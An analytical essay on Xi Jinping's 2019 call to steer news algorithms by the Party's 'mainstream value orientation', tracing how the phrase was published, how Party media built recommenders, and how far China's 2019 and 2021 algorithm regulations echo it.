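# Xi Jinping's 2019 call to steer algorithms by mainstream values

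## What Xi said on 25 January 2019 and when the words were published

On 25 January 2019 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, gave a speech on the future of the news media to the Politburo, the Party's 25 top officials. In one sentence he called for using AI at every stage of news work and for "mainstream value orientation" to steer "algorithms" (用主流价值导向驾驭"算法").

The clause on algorithms is eleven characters long. Writers on Chinese technology policy now quote it as an ideological root of the rules that China issued in December 2021 for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses and ranks what each user of an app sees. But Xi may have been giving an order to the Party's own newspapers and broadcasters, and other causes may have done more to shape the rules. The official news report of the speech in January did not contain the clause, which appeared in print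 in March.

### A study session at a newspaper

Xi was speaking at a collective study session, where the Politburo hears a briefing on one subject, discusses it and then listens to the general secretary. The format has changed little. The official report of a November 2025 session, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a professor explaining online governance, the members discussing it, and Xi speaking last. The sessions are also aimed at people who do not attend. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI*, on a 2018 session about AI, lists "facilitating policy implementation" and leaders' "image building" among their functions. A speech at a session carries great authority inside the Party, but it is not a law.

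The subject in January 2019 was "the omnimedia era and media convergence". Chinascope's *Xi Jinping Speaks about Omnimedia* defines omnimedia (全媒体) as communication that combines every channel, from print to mobile phones, with every form, from text to video.

The Politburo normally studies in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, but this session took place at the offices of the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. Only two of the 55 sessions since the Party congress of 2012 took place outside the compound, and this was the second, according to study materials from Henan Agricultural University, which reprint the official Chinese report and several articles about the session. According to the same materials, the organisers wanted the "classroom" on the front line of media convergence. Members looked at electronic newspaper boards and at the "central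 kitchen", a newsroom that produces stories for the paper, the website, the apps and public screens. They then went to the control centre of People's Daily Online, where its president, Ye Zhenzhen, gave the briefing. All seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee came, which Hong Kong Free Press (2019) took as perhaps the clearest sign yet of how much the Party cared about digital development and about controlling its political effects.

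### Three Party terms

Media convergence (媒体融合) is the merging of print, broadcasting and digital media, and in China it is also a Party programme. China Media Project's *Xi's Ten-Year Bid to Remake China's Media* (2024) dates the programme's start to August 2014, when the leadership issued a Guiding Opinion on combining traditional and new media. Newspapers and broadcasters then opened convergence centres to produce apps, short videos and other digital content, first at the national and provincial levels and later in the counties. There was a good deal of waste, especially where local governments copied the expensive shared newsrooms known as "central kitchens".

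"Mainstream" (主流) is the word most likely to mislead an English reader, because in Party usage it means in line with the Party's position, regardless of popularity. Mainstream media are outlets run by the Party and the state, such as the People's Daily, the Xinhua news agency and China Central Television. Their job, according to the China Media Project's dictionary entry *Media Convergence*, is to guide public opinion. In August 2013 Xi complained that many people, especially the young, hardly looked at the mainstream media and got most of their information online.

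Public opinion guidance (舆论引导) is the Party's work of shaping what the public reads and thinks. China Media Project traces the idea to the crackdown on the protests of June 1989 and treats it as now synonymous with media control. That definition is a little narrow for this speech, since Xi asked for more and better propaganda at least as insistently as he asked for restrictions. He also illustrated the use of public opinion with a story, which appears in the full text reprinted on 18 March by *支书参阅* (2019), a Shanghai Jiao Tong University bulletin for student Party branch secretaries. Chen Sheng and Wu Guang, who rebelled against the Qin dynasty in 209 BC, had someone write "Chen Sheng will be king" on silk and stuff it into a fish's belly. They also had someone imitate a fox crying the same message, and after a while people believed it. Xi concluded that the ancients knew very well how to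 use public opinion.

### The sentence, phrase by phrase

Xi had just remarked that media around the world were entering a phase of rapid "intelligentisation" (智能化), meaning the spread of AI through their work. The next sentence is a chain of instructions under a single "we must":

| Chinese | English |
|---|---|
| 我们要增强紧迫感和使命感 | We must strengthen our sense of urgency and mission |
| 推动关键核心技术自主创新不断实现突破 | push for continual breakthroughs in home-grown key technologies |
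| 探索将人工智能运用在新闻采集、生产、分发、接收、反馈中 | explore using AI in the gathering, production, distribution, reception and feedback of news |
| 用主流价值导向驾驭"算法" | use mainstream value orientation to steer "algorithms" |
| 全面提高舆论引导能力 | raise across the board the ability to guide public opinion |

The five stages in the third row follow a news item from the reporter to the reader and back. Recommendation algorithms operate at the distribution stage and learn from feedback such as clicks and viewing time. So the clause on algorithms follows naturally from the clause on AI, and both are about news.

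The word translated "orientation" (导向) is also part of the standard Party phrase for the correct direction of public opinion (舆论导向), which Xi used later in the speech. It implies that content should lead people in a particular direction, so a "mainstream value orientation" is a standard for selecting content according to what the Party wants public communication to promote. Xi did not list the values. Wan's academic article *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, which has the clause in its title, equates them with the core socialist values, an official list of twelve that runs from prosperity to friendship. This is a sensible guess because the list is the Party's usual answer to which values are mainstream, but Xi did not mention it in the speech.

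The verb 驾驭 originally meant driving a horse or a carriage, and both characters contain the sign for a horse. By extension it means to master something powerful and make it go where one wants. "Steer" and "harness" each convey part of this meaning, but "restrict" does not, because a driver needs the horse to run. Another passage of the speech supports this reading. Xi recalled two of his standing requirements for online communication, that "positive energy" (uplifting content) is the general demand and that being able to control the medium is what counts. He then added a third, that using it well is the real skill.

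Xi did not explain the quotation marks around "algorithms" either. Elsewhere in the speech such marks set off catchphrases and borrowed expressions, while "artificial intelligence" and "big data" appear without them. This usage suggests fairly strongly that "algorithms" here has the narrower sense it had acquired in public debate, the software behind personalised news feeds. Earlier in the speech Xi had quoted a saying that people used to look for information and now information looks for people, which describes such feeds well.

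In this clause, Xi didn't specify whose algorithms he meant. He could have meant those behind the feeds of commercial apps such as Toutiao, a news aggregator that an official campaign had already targeted, or the recommendation systems that Party media were building for themselves. In the preceding paragraph, he told Party media both to build their own mobile platforms and to manage and use commercial ones.

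The last phrase, "raise the ability to guide public opinion", gives the purpose of the instructions before it. Chinese grammar also allows it to be read as one more instruction in the list, but it describes a result that the earlier instructions would help achieve. The sentence does not mention protecting users from addiction, unfair prices or discrimination.

### The January readout and the March text

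Xinhua published its readout, the official news summary of the speech, on the day of the session. *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published the speech itself fifty days later. *中央强调加快推动媒体融合发展，继续关注广电板块* (Xu and Zhou, 2019), a stockbroker's note written the day after, lists it in issue 6, dated 16 March. CCAS, an Indian research centre on China, records that the People's Daily reported the article on the day it was published.

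The two versions differ in wording as well as length. The table shows the sentence on AI and the passages relevant to commercial platforms or regulation.

| Passage | January readout | March text |
|---|---|---|
| Explore AI from news gathering to feedback | Yes | Yes |
| Use mainstream value orientation to steer "algorithms" | No | Yes |
| Raise the ability to guide public opinion | Yes | Yes |
| Handle relations between mainstream media and commercial platforms | Yes | Yes |
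| "Manage well and use well" commercial and social platforms (管好用好) | No | Yes |
| No medium is "a place outside the law" (法外之地) | No | Yes |
| The responsible departments must carry out their supervisory duties | No | Yes |
| Strengthen the management of new media according to law | Yes | Yes |
| "One standard" for traditional and new media (一个标准) | No | Yes |
| Regulate the use of data and guard against the risks of big data | Yes | Yes |
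| Treat online content as a matter of political, cultural and ideological security | Yes | No |

So in January the phrases on either side of the algorithms clause were already public, but the clause itself was not. The People's Daily commentary on the session, which Henan Agricultural University also reprints, lacks the clause too. It goes straight from exploring AI to raising the ability to guide public opinion.

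Neither version gives a reason for the omission. Perhaps the best explanation is that the editors were shortening the text, since the readout also drops the call for home-grown technology from the same sentence, along with the fish, the fox and much else. But cutting eleven characters from the middle of a sentence saves very little space, so an editor may have had another motive. A wish to spare the commercial platforms would explain why all three of the quoted lines about platforms and equal treatment are missing too, but it does not fit well with the rest of the readout. The readout keeps the demand for stronger management of new media and the warning about big data, and its line on ideological security is sterner than anything in the corresponding passage of the March text.

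That last line also shows that the two versions were edited separately, so the March text is more than the readout with the cuts restored. The March text begins with "today" and ends with a note that dates the speech to 25 January, so Xi probably did speak the clause to the Politburo that day. But editors at *Qiushi* could have added or polished words before printing, and the two published versions alone can't rule that out. An official or company manager who relied on the January readout would have known that Xi wanted AI in newsrooms and firmer management of new media, but the phrase about steering algorithms only became public in March.

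In November 2020 Xu Lin, a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, used a version of one of the omitted lines. He told a conference of officials, journalists and internet companies that there was no land outside the law and no "enclave" of public opinion. Xi's version in the March text covers every form of media, online or offline, on large screens or small. Xu's version, as translated by China Media Project, explicitly adds commercial platforms.

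### What happens to the sentence in English

The Chinese readout did not include the clause, so Xinhua's own English report could not have settled how to translate it. Xinhua's *Xi stresses integrated media development* (2019), which the Chinese government's website carried on 26 January, mentions AI only in news gathering, generation, distribution, receiving and feedback. It omits the purpose given in the Chinese readout. *Xi urges greater use of new media* (Xu and Cao, 2019), the report in the state-run China Daily, does not mention AI. DigiChina noted that official media had also supplied "considerably less detail in English" about the previous year's session on AI. Publication in *Qiushi* did not immediately fix the omission, since the summary by CCAS includes the five stages of news work but does not mention algorithms.

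Translators who include the clause have used "steer", "harness" and "guide" for the verb, but this choice matters less than what they leave out. "Use mainstream values to guide algorithms" omits "orientation", so it no longer suggests a standard for choosing content, and a reader who does not know the Party's sense of "mainstream" will take it for a call to respect widely shared values. If the translator also drops the closing phrase, the translation loses the link to public opinion guidance.

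Quoting the clause without the words before it is the most misleading, because nothing then connects it with news, and a remark from a speech on Party media looks like a policy for algorithms in general. This also happens in Chinese. Wan puts the clause in quotation marks and includes its purpose in the body of the article, but the title omits both, and the abstract presents the shortened phrase as a way to govern algorithms through socialist values.

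## The remark read as an instruction to the Party's own media

In context, the clause on algorithms looks like advice about running a news organisation. On this reading, Xi was telling Party newspapers and broadcasters to build or use recommendation systems and make them favour what the Party wants people to read. Private companies are relevant as competitors and suppliers of technology, but he was not announcing rules for them.

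### The case from the speech

This reading fits both the newspaper setting and the purpose stated at the end of Xi's sentence on AI, which is to guide public opinion better. On the tour before the briefing, Xi told Party papers, periodicals, broadcasters and websites to use new technology boldly so that their propaganda would have the greatest possible effect. The sentence on AI can easily be read as a more detailed version of that instruction.

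Another argument for this reading comes from the five stages of news work. The first is gathering news, and China's regulators don't let most internet companies gather political news. For a Columbia Journalism Review report, researchers from Columbia University's Tow Center interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations between September 2019 and August 2020. An editor at a news aggregator told them that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet content regulator, allowed original content only in fields such as finance, technology and sport. Toutiao could therefore distribute a story about the Politburo but could not send a reporter to write one. Only an organisation with reporting rights could use AI at all five stages.

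A sceptic could fairly object that this isn't conclusive, because the "we" of the sentence is the Party leadership, which directs regulators as well as newspapers. But anyone who takes the clause to be about private companies has to suppose that Xi switched addressees mid-sentence and then switched back.

### The first reactions

The People's Daily commentary, which does not include the clause on algorithms, treats the speech as a list of tasks for the media, with managing new media according to law as a separate item. Another official commentary from the same days calls for the media to use AI and other new technology to maximise the effect of propaganda.

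David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, also read the speech as a plan for Party media. In an analysis that Hong Kong Free Press republished, he wrote that the speech's main point was the need to remake the whole state-dominated media system as its printed papers faded. In his reading, a new generation of digital products would allow the leadership to dominate the realm of ideas. He discussed the "central kitchen" at some length and did not mention AI.

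These reactions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the writers had only the January readout and could not have commented on the clause. The reactions do show that both the Party's newspaper and a close foreign observer took the rest of the speech to be about Party media.

In February, Bandurski considered what the Party's digital plans would mean in practice in *The Dawn of the Little Red Phone* (2019), using the example of Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app from the Central Propaganda Department. The app had launched on New Year's Day, more than three weeks before the speech. Users earned 0.1 points for reading an article and a full point for half an hour of reading or viewing, and points doubled on weekday evenings between 8:30 and 10. One person wrote online that local education officials had ordered teachers to use the app, and that their mother, a teacher approaching 50, had to collect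 40 points a day.

An app like this has little need to predict what users will click on, because their employers can order them to read it. Recommendation mattered much more to most Party outlets, whose readers could switch to Toutiao.

### What Party media built

Party media had started some of this work before Xi spoke. Xinhua had used a writing robot since 2015 and presented an AI newsreader in November 2018. The People's Daily app launched "People's Account" (人民号), a platform for other publishers, on 11 June 2018. According to *How to Construct New Mainstream Media Platforms* (2023), an account of a 2018 symposium, the platform added a grading scheme in September 2018. An algorithm assessed each account on content quality, publishing frequency, innovation and engagement with readers, and gave extra weight to original work and short videos. Accounts that reached a certain grade received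 special benefits.

This algorithm graded publishers rather than choosing articles for individual readers, but the political purpose was already explicit. Zhang Yong, a CAC official, told the symposium that the new platform would strengthen mainstream voices and reduce the space for "negative noise". More than 7,000 media organisations were on the platform by the time of the Politburo's visit. So if Xi was instructing Party media to use algorithms, he was partly endorsing work that his hosts had begun.

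On 19 September 2019, the People's Daily opened an Intelligent Media Research Institute to experiment with AI in gathering and distributing news, Quartz reported. The institute's members included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of Toutiao. The newspaper also announced a short-video app, People's Daily+, developed with the video company Kuaishou, and an AI laboratory with the search company Baidu. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the laboratory would use AI in every aspect of media, from producing content to recommending it. This is close to Xi's list of stages, although Li did not mention the speech in the remarks Quartz reported.

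The Tow Center's interviewees at state-funded outlets also described new channels with personalised recommendations, many of them opened in 2019. The timing fits this reading of Xi's remark, but the interviewees mostly cited competition as the reason. Toutiao had shown how long a personalised feed could keep people reading, and a state media manager said an outlet needed recommendations to get users to open its app more than once a day. Some outlets had commercial platforms build the systems for them. A state media editor conceded that no professional media organisation in China could match the traffic of Tencent or Toutiao.

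Two large outlets have named their recommenders. The People's Daily app has a "mainstream algorithm" (主流算法), and China Media Group, the parent of China Central Television, has a "CMG algorithm" (总台算法). The first name echoes Xi's clause, but neither name shows what the system uses besides predicted clicks. An editor of a state media app provided better evidence, telling the Tow Center researchers that the app's algorithm gave more weight than a commercial one to "public welfare and responsibility". The editor did not say how much more, and an editor in that position has an obvious reason to describe the product this way.

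Personalisation also has a drawback for an outlet meant to guide opinion, because it sends different people different news. The Tow Center researchers found that media companies largely cut back on it at the height of the COVID-19 epidemic and pushed information about the virus instead.

### How a value score changes the order

The editor's remark about weights describes a simple mechanism. A recommender first predicts how likely a reader is to click on each article. The operator can then give every article a second score for how well it serves the outlet's values, multiply that score by a chosen weight, and add the result to the first:

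total = predicted-click score + weight × value score

Here is an invented example with three articles, each scored out of 100. The numbers do not come from any real system.

| Article | Predicted clicks | Value | Total with weight 0.25 | Total with weight 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A film star's divorce | 80 | 10 | 82.5 | 85 |
| A guide to new pension rules | 60 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| A village's escape from poverty | 50 | 90 | 72.5 | 95 |

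The divorce story ranks first and the village story last when only clicks count. Giving mainstream values a weight of 0.25 changes every total but leaves the order the same, while a weight of 0.5 reverses it. An outlet can therefore truthfully advertise an algorithm that includes mainstream values while its readers see the same feed they would have seen without them, and outsiders can't tell unless they know the weight.

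A village story with a high weight displaces something that more people would have opened. A manager at one news aggregator told the Tow Center researchers that the figures fell whenever staff intervened by hand. Chinese news apps, including Toutiao, also pin politically important articles to the top of the page. Pinning is cruder than a value score, but it guarantees the position whatever the algorithm predicts.

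The value score is hard to compute. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mainstream values dimension system and computational model*, tried to identify which mainstream values a news article expresses. Their scheme has 21 dimensions, including Party leadership, cultural confidence and common prosperity, divided into 49 smaller topics. The program picks out up to 20 keywords from an article and rates each on six attributes, such as emotion and subject area. It then compares the ratings with a profile of each topic, adds up the results and returns the topics with the highest totals.

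Wang and colleagues define mainstream values in the ordinary sense, as those that most people in a society accept. They still end up with the Party's meaning, because they reason that the Party represents the great majority and that the values it promotes must therefore be the majority's. They also draw many of their keywords from a Party congress report and a volume of Xi's speeches.

Their program was a research project at the Communication University of China, and its output would need more work before it could be used to rank a feed. It identifies an article's topic more readily than its attitude. Its four emotion settings are neutral, happiness, dedication and patriotism, with none for anger or criticism. It could well put a complaint about hospital waiting times and a tribute to hospital staff under the same heading, though an editor concerned with public opinion guidance would want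 to treat them very differently.

### Whose algorithms?

By 2025 Party media had many apps and accounts, and some had added generative AI. Dazhong News and Chuanguan News, two provincial outlets, were among the first to announce that they had connected their services to the Chinese model DeepSeek. But in *新闻生产平台化*, an article on news production and platforms, Yu Guoming, Li Fan and Jin Liping (2025) argue that the mainstream media still depend on commercial platforms and control neither the data nor the rules, and that the power to guide public opinion has moved from newsrooms into the code of algorithm engineers. On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, a news video's reach depends on how many people finish it, interact with it and take a further step such as following the account.

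Yu and his co-authors give the example of reporters who turn a headline about corruption into one about an official's "hobby" causing a stir, because they fear the platform's algorithm will demote a sensitive subject. They are making an argument and do not measure how often this happens. If it is at all common, commercial algorithms are steering Party journalists, which is the reverse of what Xi asked for. Yu Guoming and Liu Yuhan (2026) were still urging mainstream media to build their own technical base or take the initiative over algorithms and data.

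This dependence strengthens the main objection to the reading. In the same speech, Xi called for managing commercial platforms and for official supervision. If most people saw Party news through other companies' feeds, an instruction that covered only the Party's own apps would have done little to guide public opinion.

Defenders of this reading can reply that Xi made those demands in other sentences. He explicitly called for supervision and assigned it to the responsible departments, while the clause on algorithms mentions no regulator, law or company.

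I think the reply works for the question of whom Xi was addressing, but much less well for the question of whose algorithms he meant, because an editor can try to influence a feed that belongs to somebody else. At a forum in March 2025, Wang Gaofei, chief executive of the large social media platform Weibo, described labels that news outlets can attach to their posts, including one for "themed propaganda" (Li Zhengwei, Lei Miaoxin and Zhou Shixing, 2025). Weibo then uses the labels to give original posts extra weight in its recommendations. The outlet makes the value judgement and the private company's algorithm does the ranking, which fits Xi's words at least as well as a recommender inside the People's Daily app does.

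## The remark read as a root of China's algorithm rules

Weibo also has a legal reason to give such posts extra weight. On 31 December 2021 the CAC and three other agencies signed the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services (the 2021 Provisions), which took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientation" (坚持主流价值导向), according to the translation published with the Chinese text in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Six of those eight characters also appear in Xi's clause. People who regard the remark as a root of the rules can cite that match, although the two writers who emphasize the remark most argue mainly from ideology.

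### Brussee's framework and Wan's model of power

Vincent Brussee, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), opens China Observers' *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China's Online Ecosystem* with a short form of Xi's remark, "We must use mainstream values to steer algorithms". He then discusses China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. He thinks each set of rules is a fairly blunt, improvised response to a new technology, but argues that they all draw on one ideological framework for online expression. In that framework, information is a public good, and the Party decides what is good for the public.

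Brussee also explains why algorithms matter so much to the framework. When censors delete a post, other content takes its place, and a recommendation algorithm can fill that space with content the Party likes. Without this steering, the algorithm can also put people in a filter bubble, where they see mostly views like their own and may come to reject an official message, such as the call to have more children.

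Brussee argues that the speech and the rules share a way of thinking. He doesn't try to show that the drafters worked from the speech, and he quotes it mainly to illustrate the framework. He also accepts that some of the rules, including the safeguards for children, are not political.

Wan Xinrong of Sun Yat-sen University's School of Marxism goes further. In the 2024 article that takes its title from the clause, Wan calls steering algorithms by mainstream values a "model of power governance" (权力治理模式). The argument starts from Xi's five stages of news work and finds a danger in each:

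- **Gathering:** platforms label people, and the labels harden into stereotypes.
- **Production:** content arrives so fast that readers skim it, and the Party's long narratives break into fragments.
- **Distribution:** personalised feeds shut users in "information cocoons", Wan's term for filter bubbles.
- **Reception:** online opinion leaders take over the media's role of deciding which subjects matter.
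- **Feedback:** whatever draws traffic gets shown more, so Party media lose control of their channels.

Wan's remedy is for the Party to hold three kinds of power. Leadership means deciding what algorithms are for instead of leaving that to the pursuit of profit. Management means correcting the platforms' fixation on efficiency, and control of discourse means winning attention for the Party's message in the feeds. Wan says the verb 驾驭 stands for power. Some of the proposals are practical, such as giving mainstream content more weight in recommendations and sorting recommended items into propaganda, high-quality work and hot topics.

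Wan never names the 2021 Provisions but repeats parts of them. He tells operators not to build models that lure users into addiction or excessive spending, which is very close to Article 8. The article's advice on disclosing how algorithms work follows another official text, the September 2021 guiding opinions, almost word for word. So Wan treats duties from the rules as ways of putting Xi's remark into practice. But Wan was writing more than two years after the rules came out, and a scholar of Party ideology has good reason to present existing policy as an application of Xi's words. The article is better evidence of how the Party's theorists explain the rules than of how the CAC wrote them.

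The phrase had some official standing before 2024. The National Social Science Fund supported Wan's work through a grant for a project named after the clause and its stated purpose. The project number begins with 21, which suggests 2021, the year of the algorithm rules. Another Chinese article, *算法治理的整合型沟通架构*, presents Party leadership as the basic principle of the whole system of algorithm governance, in which regulators, technical standards and platforms each have a role.

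### The wording from 2019 to 2021

The legal texts are a better test than the commentary. This table follows the wording through them.

| Text | Date | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech in *Qiushi* | 16 March 2019 | Use mainstream value orientation to steer "algorithms" | Political instruction |
| Draft provisions on online content | September 2019 | Build recommendation systems that promote mainstream values | Proposal |
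| Final provisions on online content | 15 December 2019 | "Encourage" platforms to uphold mainstream value orientation (鼓励) | Encouragement |
| Guiding opinions on algorithms | 17 September 2021 | Correct political direction, public opinion orientation and value orientation | Policy goal |
| The 2021 Provisions | 31 December 2021 | Providers "shall" uphold mainstream value orientation (应当) | Legal duty |

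The first draft came about six months after *Qiushi* published the speech. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’*, the draft covered all kinds of platforms, from news and social media to games and shopping. Platforms with personalised feeds were to build mainstream values into their recommendation systems and let staff override the results. The draft is close to Xi's clause in both substance and time, but the newspaper did not connect it with his speech. It wrote that the idea had gained ground among academics, state media and officials, and cited a People's Daily commentary from 2018, the year before Xi spoke.

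The final content provisions took effect on 1 March 2020. They divide online content into positive, negative and illegal, the three types at the centre of Brussee's framework. China Media Project (2020) noted that earlier Party language had made "positive propaganda" a duty of the news media and had seldom spelled out what it was, whereas the new provisions list seven kinds of encouraged content and address anyone who produces content online. If Xi's remark was originally an instruction to Party media, this is roughly the step that would have extended it to everyone else.

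The guiding opinions of September 2021 stand out in the series because they don't contain the phrase "mainstream value orientation". Nine agencies, including the Central Propaganda Department, issued them and set a target of about three years for building a system to govern algorithms. In DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), the passage on ideology credits Xi's thinking on making China a "cyber superpower" and does not mention the 2019 speech.

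However, the next sentence of the same passage repeats the three requirements for online communication from Xi's January 2019 speech: positive energy, control and good use. Neither Brussee nor Wan mentions this match, although it links the speech to the algorithm rules more closely than the six shared characters do. It does not prove that the drafters worked directly from the speech, because a leader's formula can become a stock phrase in two and a half years.

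None of the legal texts uses Xi's verb. They require providers to "uphold" mainstream value orientation, which is the usual verb for a principle in Chinese official documents. The rules also cover far more services than the speech did. Xi was talking about news, while Article 2 of the 2021 Provisions covers search filters, rankings, generated content and the systems that dispatch work to drivers and couriers. As written, this duty applies to all of them.

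### What platforms must do with each type of content

The 2021 Provisions rely on the 2019 categories, so it helps to begin there. "Negative" translates 不良, which other translators render as "harmful".

| Type | Examples in the 2019 provisions | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Xi Jinping Thought, Party policy, economic achievements, core socialist values | Encouraged to display it in prominent places |
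| Negative | Exaggerated headlines, celebrity scandals, sexual innuendo, gore, vulgarity | Must guard against it and keep it out of prominent places |
| Illegal | Threats to national security, insults to heroes and martyrs, pornography, rumours that disturb public order | Must not spread it |

When a platform discovers negative or illegal content, it must act at once, keep records and report to the authorities. Article 11 lists the prominent places in thirteen entries, which include front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows, as well as the recommendation area of a shopping site and the words a Chinese typing program suggests.

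Article 12 applies these categories to algorithms. A platform with personalised recommendations must use a model that meets the requirements of Articles 10 and 11, and it must let staff intervene and users choose. But Article 11 only encourages platforms to show positive content. On a strict reading, the 2019 text required a recommender to exclude illegal content and keep negative content out of prominent places, but not to promote anything. Brussee writes that platforms must promote positive information, which fits the 2021 Provisions better than the 2019 text.

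The 2021 Provisions turned the encouragement into an obligation. Suppose a user keeps opening posts that promote online gambling, which is illegal content. Article 9 requires the platform to keep a database of features for recognising such posts and to stop transmitting any it finds. Article 10 extends the controls to the user's profile, barring the platform from recording gambling as an interest and recommending more posts about it.

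Article 11 requires platforms to set up a way for staff to intervene and to "actively present" information that fits mainstream value orientation on front pages, hot-search lists, rankings, selected topics and pop-ups. An algorithm may count searches and propose an order for a hot-search list, but the operator remains responsible for the result. If the top ten topics are all about film stars, leaving the list unchanged would be hard to reconcile with Article 11.

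Article 14 forbids platforms from using algorithms to hide information, recommend it excessively, manipulate rankings or control hot searches in order to influence public opinion or escape supervision. A company that secretly raises a topic for a paying client risks breaking this rule, while one that raises a story about poverty relief is doing what Article 11 asks. Similar interventions can therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending largely on what they promote and for whom. This fits Xi's image of a driver with a horse, since the Party wants algorithms to keep influencing opinion, but under its direction.

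Article 12 also encourages platforms to remove duplicates (去重, which DigiChina translates as "de-weighting") and break up runs of similar items. Both techniques could weaken the cocoons that worry Wan. Article 17 lets users delete the tags a platform uses to profile them or switch off algorithmic recommendations, but they have no matching right to remove the mainstream items from a front page.

The penalties are less strict than the language suggests. A company that breaks Article 10 or Article 14 can receive a warning and, if the case is serious or it refuses to correct the problem, a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The 2021 Provisions set no fine for breaking Article 6 or Article 11, the two that mention mainstream value orientation, and refer officials to other laws and regulations. Even so, Brussee points out that Chinese regulators judge platforms by outcomes as well as by the measures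 they take, and that most of these companies depend on the domestic market. The companies therefore have little room to argue and tend to remove too much content.

### What the algorithm registry records

Services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities" must also enter their algorithms in a registry. In practice the phrase refers to services that can shape what people think or bring them together to act. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider files:

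- its name and the form of the service
- the field in which it uses the algorithm
- the type of algorithm, such as personalised recommendation, ranking or search filtering
- a report assessing its own algorithm
- the information it intends to make public

If the papers are complete, the authorities have thirty working days to issue a number and publish the filing. The provider must then display the number on its website or app with a link to the published information. It has ten working days to report a change and twenty to cancel the filing after closing the service. A provider that files false material can lose its registration and pay a fine. The same services must also undergo a security assessment.

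The registry shows officials who uses which algorithms and for what purpose. It does not require companies to state how much weight their algorithms give to mainstream values, although a company could describe this in the self-assessment. Article 16 requires platforms to tell users about the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their algorithms, but a general description can easily leave out the weight too.

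### Whether officials cite the sentence

If the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had thought of the rules as carrying out Xi's sentence, its explanations of them would be a natural place to quote it, but no such quotation has turned up. The fullest explanation is the CAC's commentary *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, published on 3 March 2022, two days after the rules took effect. It sets out four principles: combining ethics with law, sharing governance among different groups, grading algorithms by risk, and balancing security with development. It mentions discrimination, information cocoons and the opacity of algorithms, but not Xi's sentence or mainstream value orientation.

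Other explanations of the content provisions also do not appear to trace them to the speech. In December 2019 an unnamed CAC official told an interviewer that the provisions clarified what counted as positive energy, and the remarks that China Media Project quotes do not mention the speech. Wu Jinchao, in a 2021 commentary published by Nihon University in Tokyo, does see Xi's ideas in the provisions. But Wu connects those ideas with a Central Committee decision made shortly before the provisions, which called for a comprehensive system of internet governance, and with Xi's earlier speeches on the internet as a battleground for public opinion.

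The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2022) published a further explanation two weeks after the 2021 Provisions came out. It interviewed Zheng Hao, who wanted algorithms to have a correct orientation and plenty of positive energy, wording taken almost exactly from the September guiding opinions. The newspaper also called the new rules a "cage" for algorithms, a rather different metaphor from "harness".

This is a small sample. The CAC often publishes several expert commentaries on a major regulation, and one of them may well quote the sentence. A missing citation would not rule out influence, since officials can follow a leader's instruction without naming the speech it came from. Still, the statement of guiding ideology in the September opinions was a clear place to credit Xi, and the drafters put something else there.

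### Later rules and the November 2025 session

Rules on synthetic content developed alongside those on recommendation. In a published Q&A on the 2019 rules for online audio and video, a CAC official said deepfakes had increased the risk that people would use such services to endanger national security and disrupt social order. The 2021 Provisions count generated and synthetic content as a form of algorithmic recommendation. Providers must label such content before passing it on, and they may not generate fake news.

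Chatbots are harder to fit into this scheme because they write the text themselves. A recommender chooses among things that people have already made, so a platform can apply mainstream values by changing the order. When Brussee was writing, the generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 were still a draft, which treated the tool as the legal "producer" of its answers. He doubted that companies could keep up with changes in what was sensitive, and gave the example of the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, when pictures of celebrating fans without masks became a problem because China was still under strict COVID-19 restrictions. Some companies responded by citing only domestic sources, others by limiting the questions users could ask.

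The 2021 wording on recommendation algorithms has become a slogan. On 30 March 2025 a CAC bureau held a session in Nanning titled "Uphold mainstream value orientation, push algorithms upward and toward good", which joins two phrases from Article 6. More than 300 officials, journalists and company managers attended. According to Li, Lei and Zhou, Weibo's Wang Gaofei told them that topics hosted by media outlets had grown by 90% among the site's top ten hot searches in the second half of 2024, and that 96% of the year's hot searches on current affairs had come from the media. These are the company's own figures, given to its regulator, but they suggest what Weibo thinks the CAC wants to hear. MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* reports that supervision will tighten further after a CAC campaign the previous year.

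Xi returned to the subject on 28 November 2025, when the Politburo held a study session on governing the "online ecosystem". According to Xinhua's official readout, *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025), he called for shaping cyberspace with positive voices and mainstream values. He wanted platforms and individual account holders to spread positive energy, and he gave mainstream media a leading role in supplying good content. He treated AI and big data as both a challenge and an aid to this work.

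The readout contains neither the 2019 phrase nor the word "algorithm". This doesn't show that Xi had dropped the idea, or even left the phrase out of his speech, because the January 2019 readout also omitted it.

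## The rules traced to other causes, and how to test the accounts

The shared wording does not explain why China wanted rules on recommendation algorithms. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, gives the most detailed explanation, and Xi plays a small part in it.

Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes policymaking as a funnel with four layers. A change in the real world creates a problem, and the ideas of Xi and the Party shape how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue about solutions, and ministries write the rules. Issues can move back and forth between layers. Xi sets the "direction of travel" and can stop anything he dislikes, but Sheehan thinks most of the work on AI rules has happened in the last two layers.

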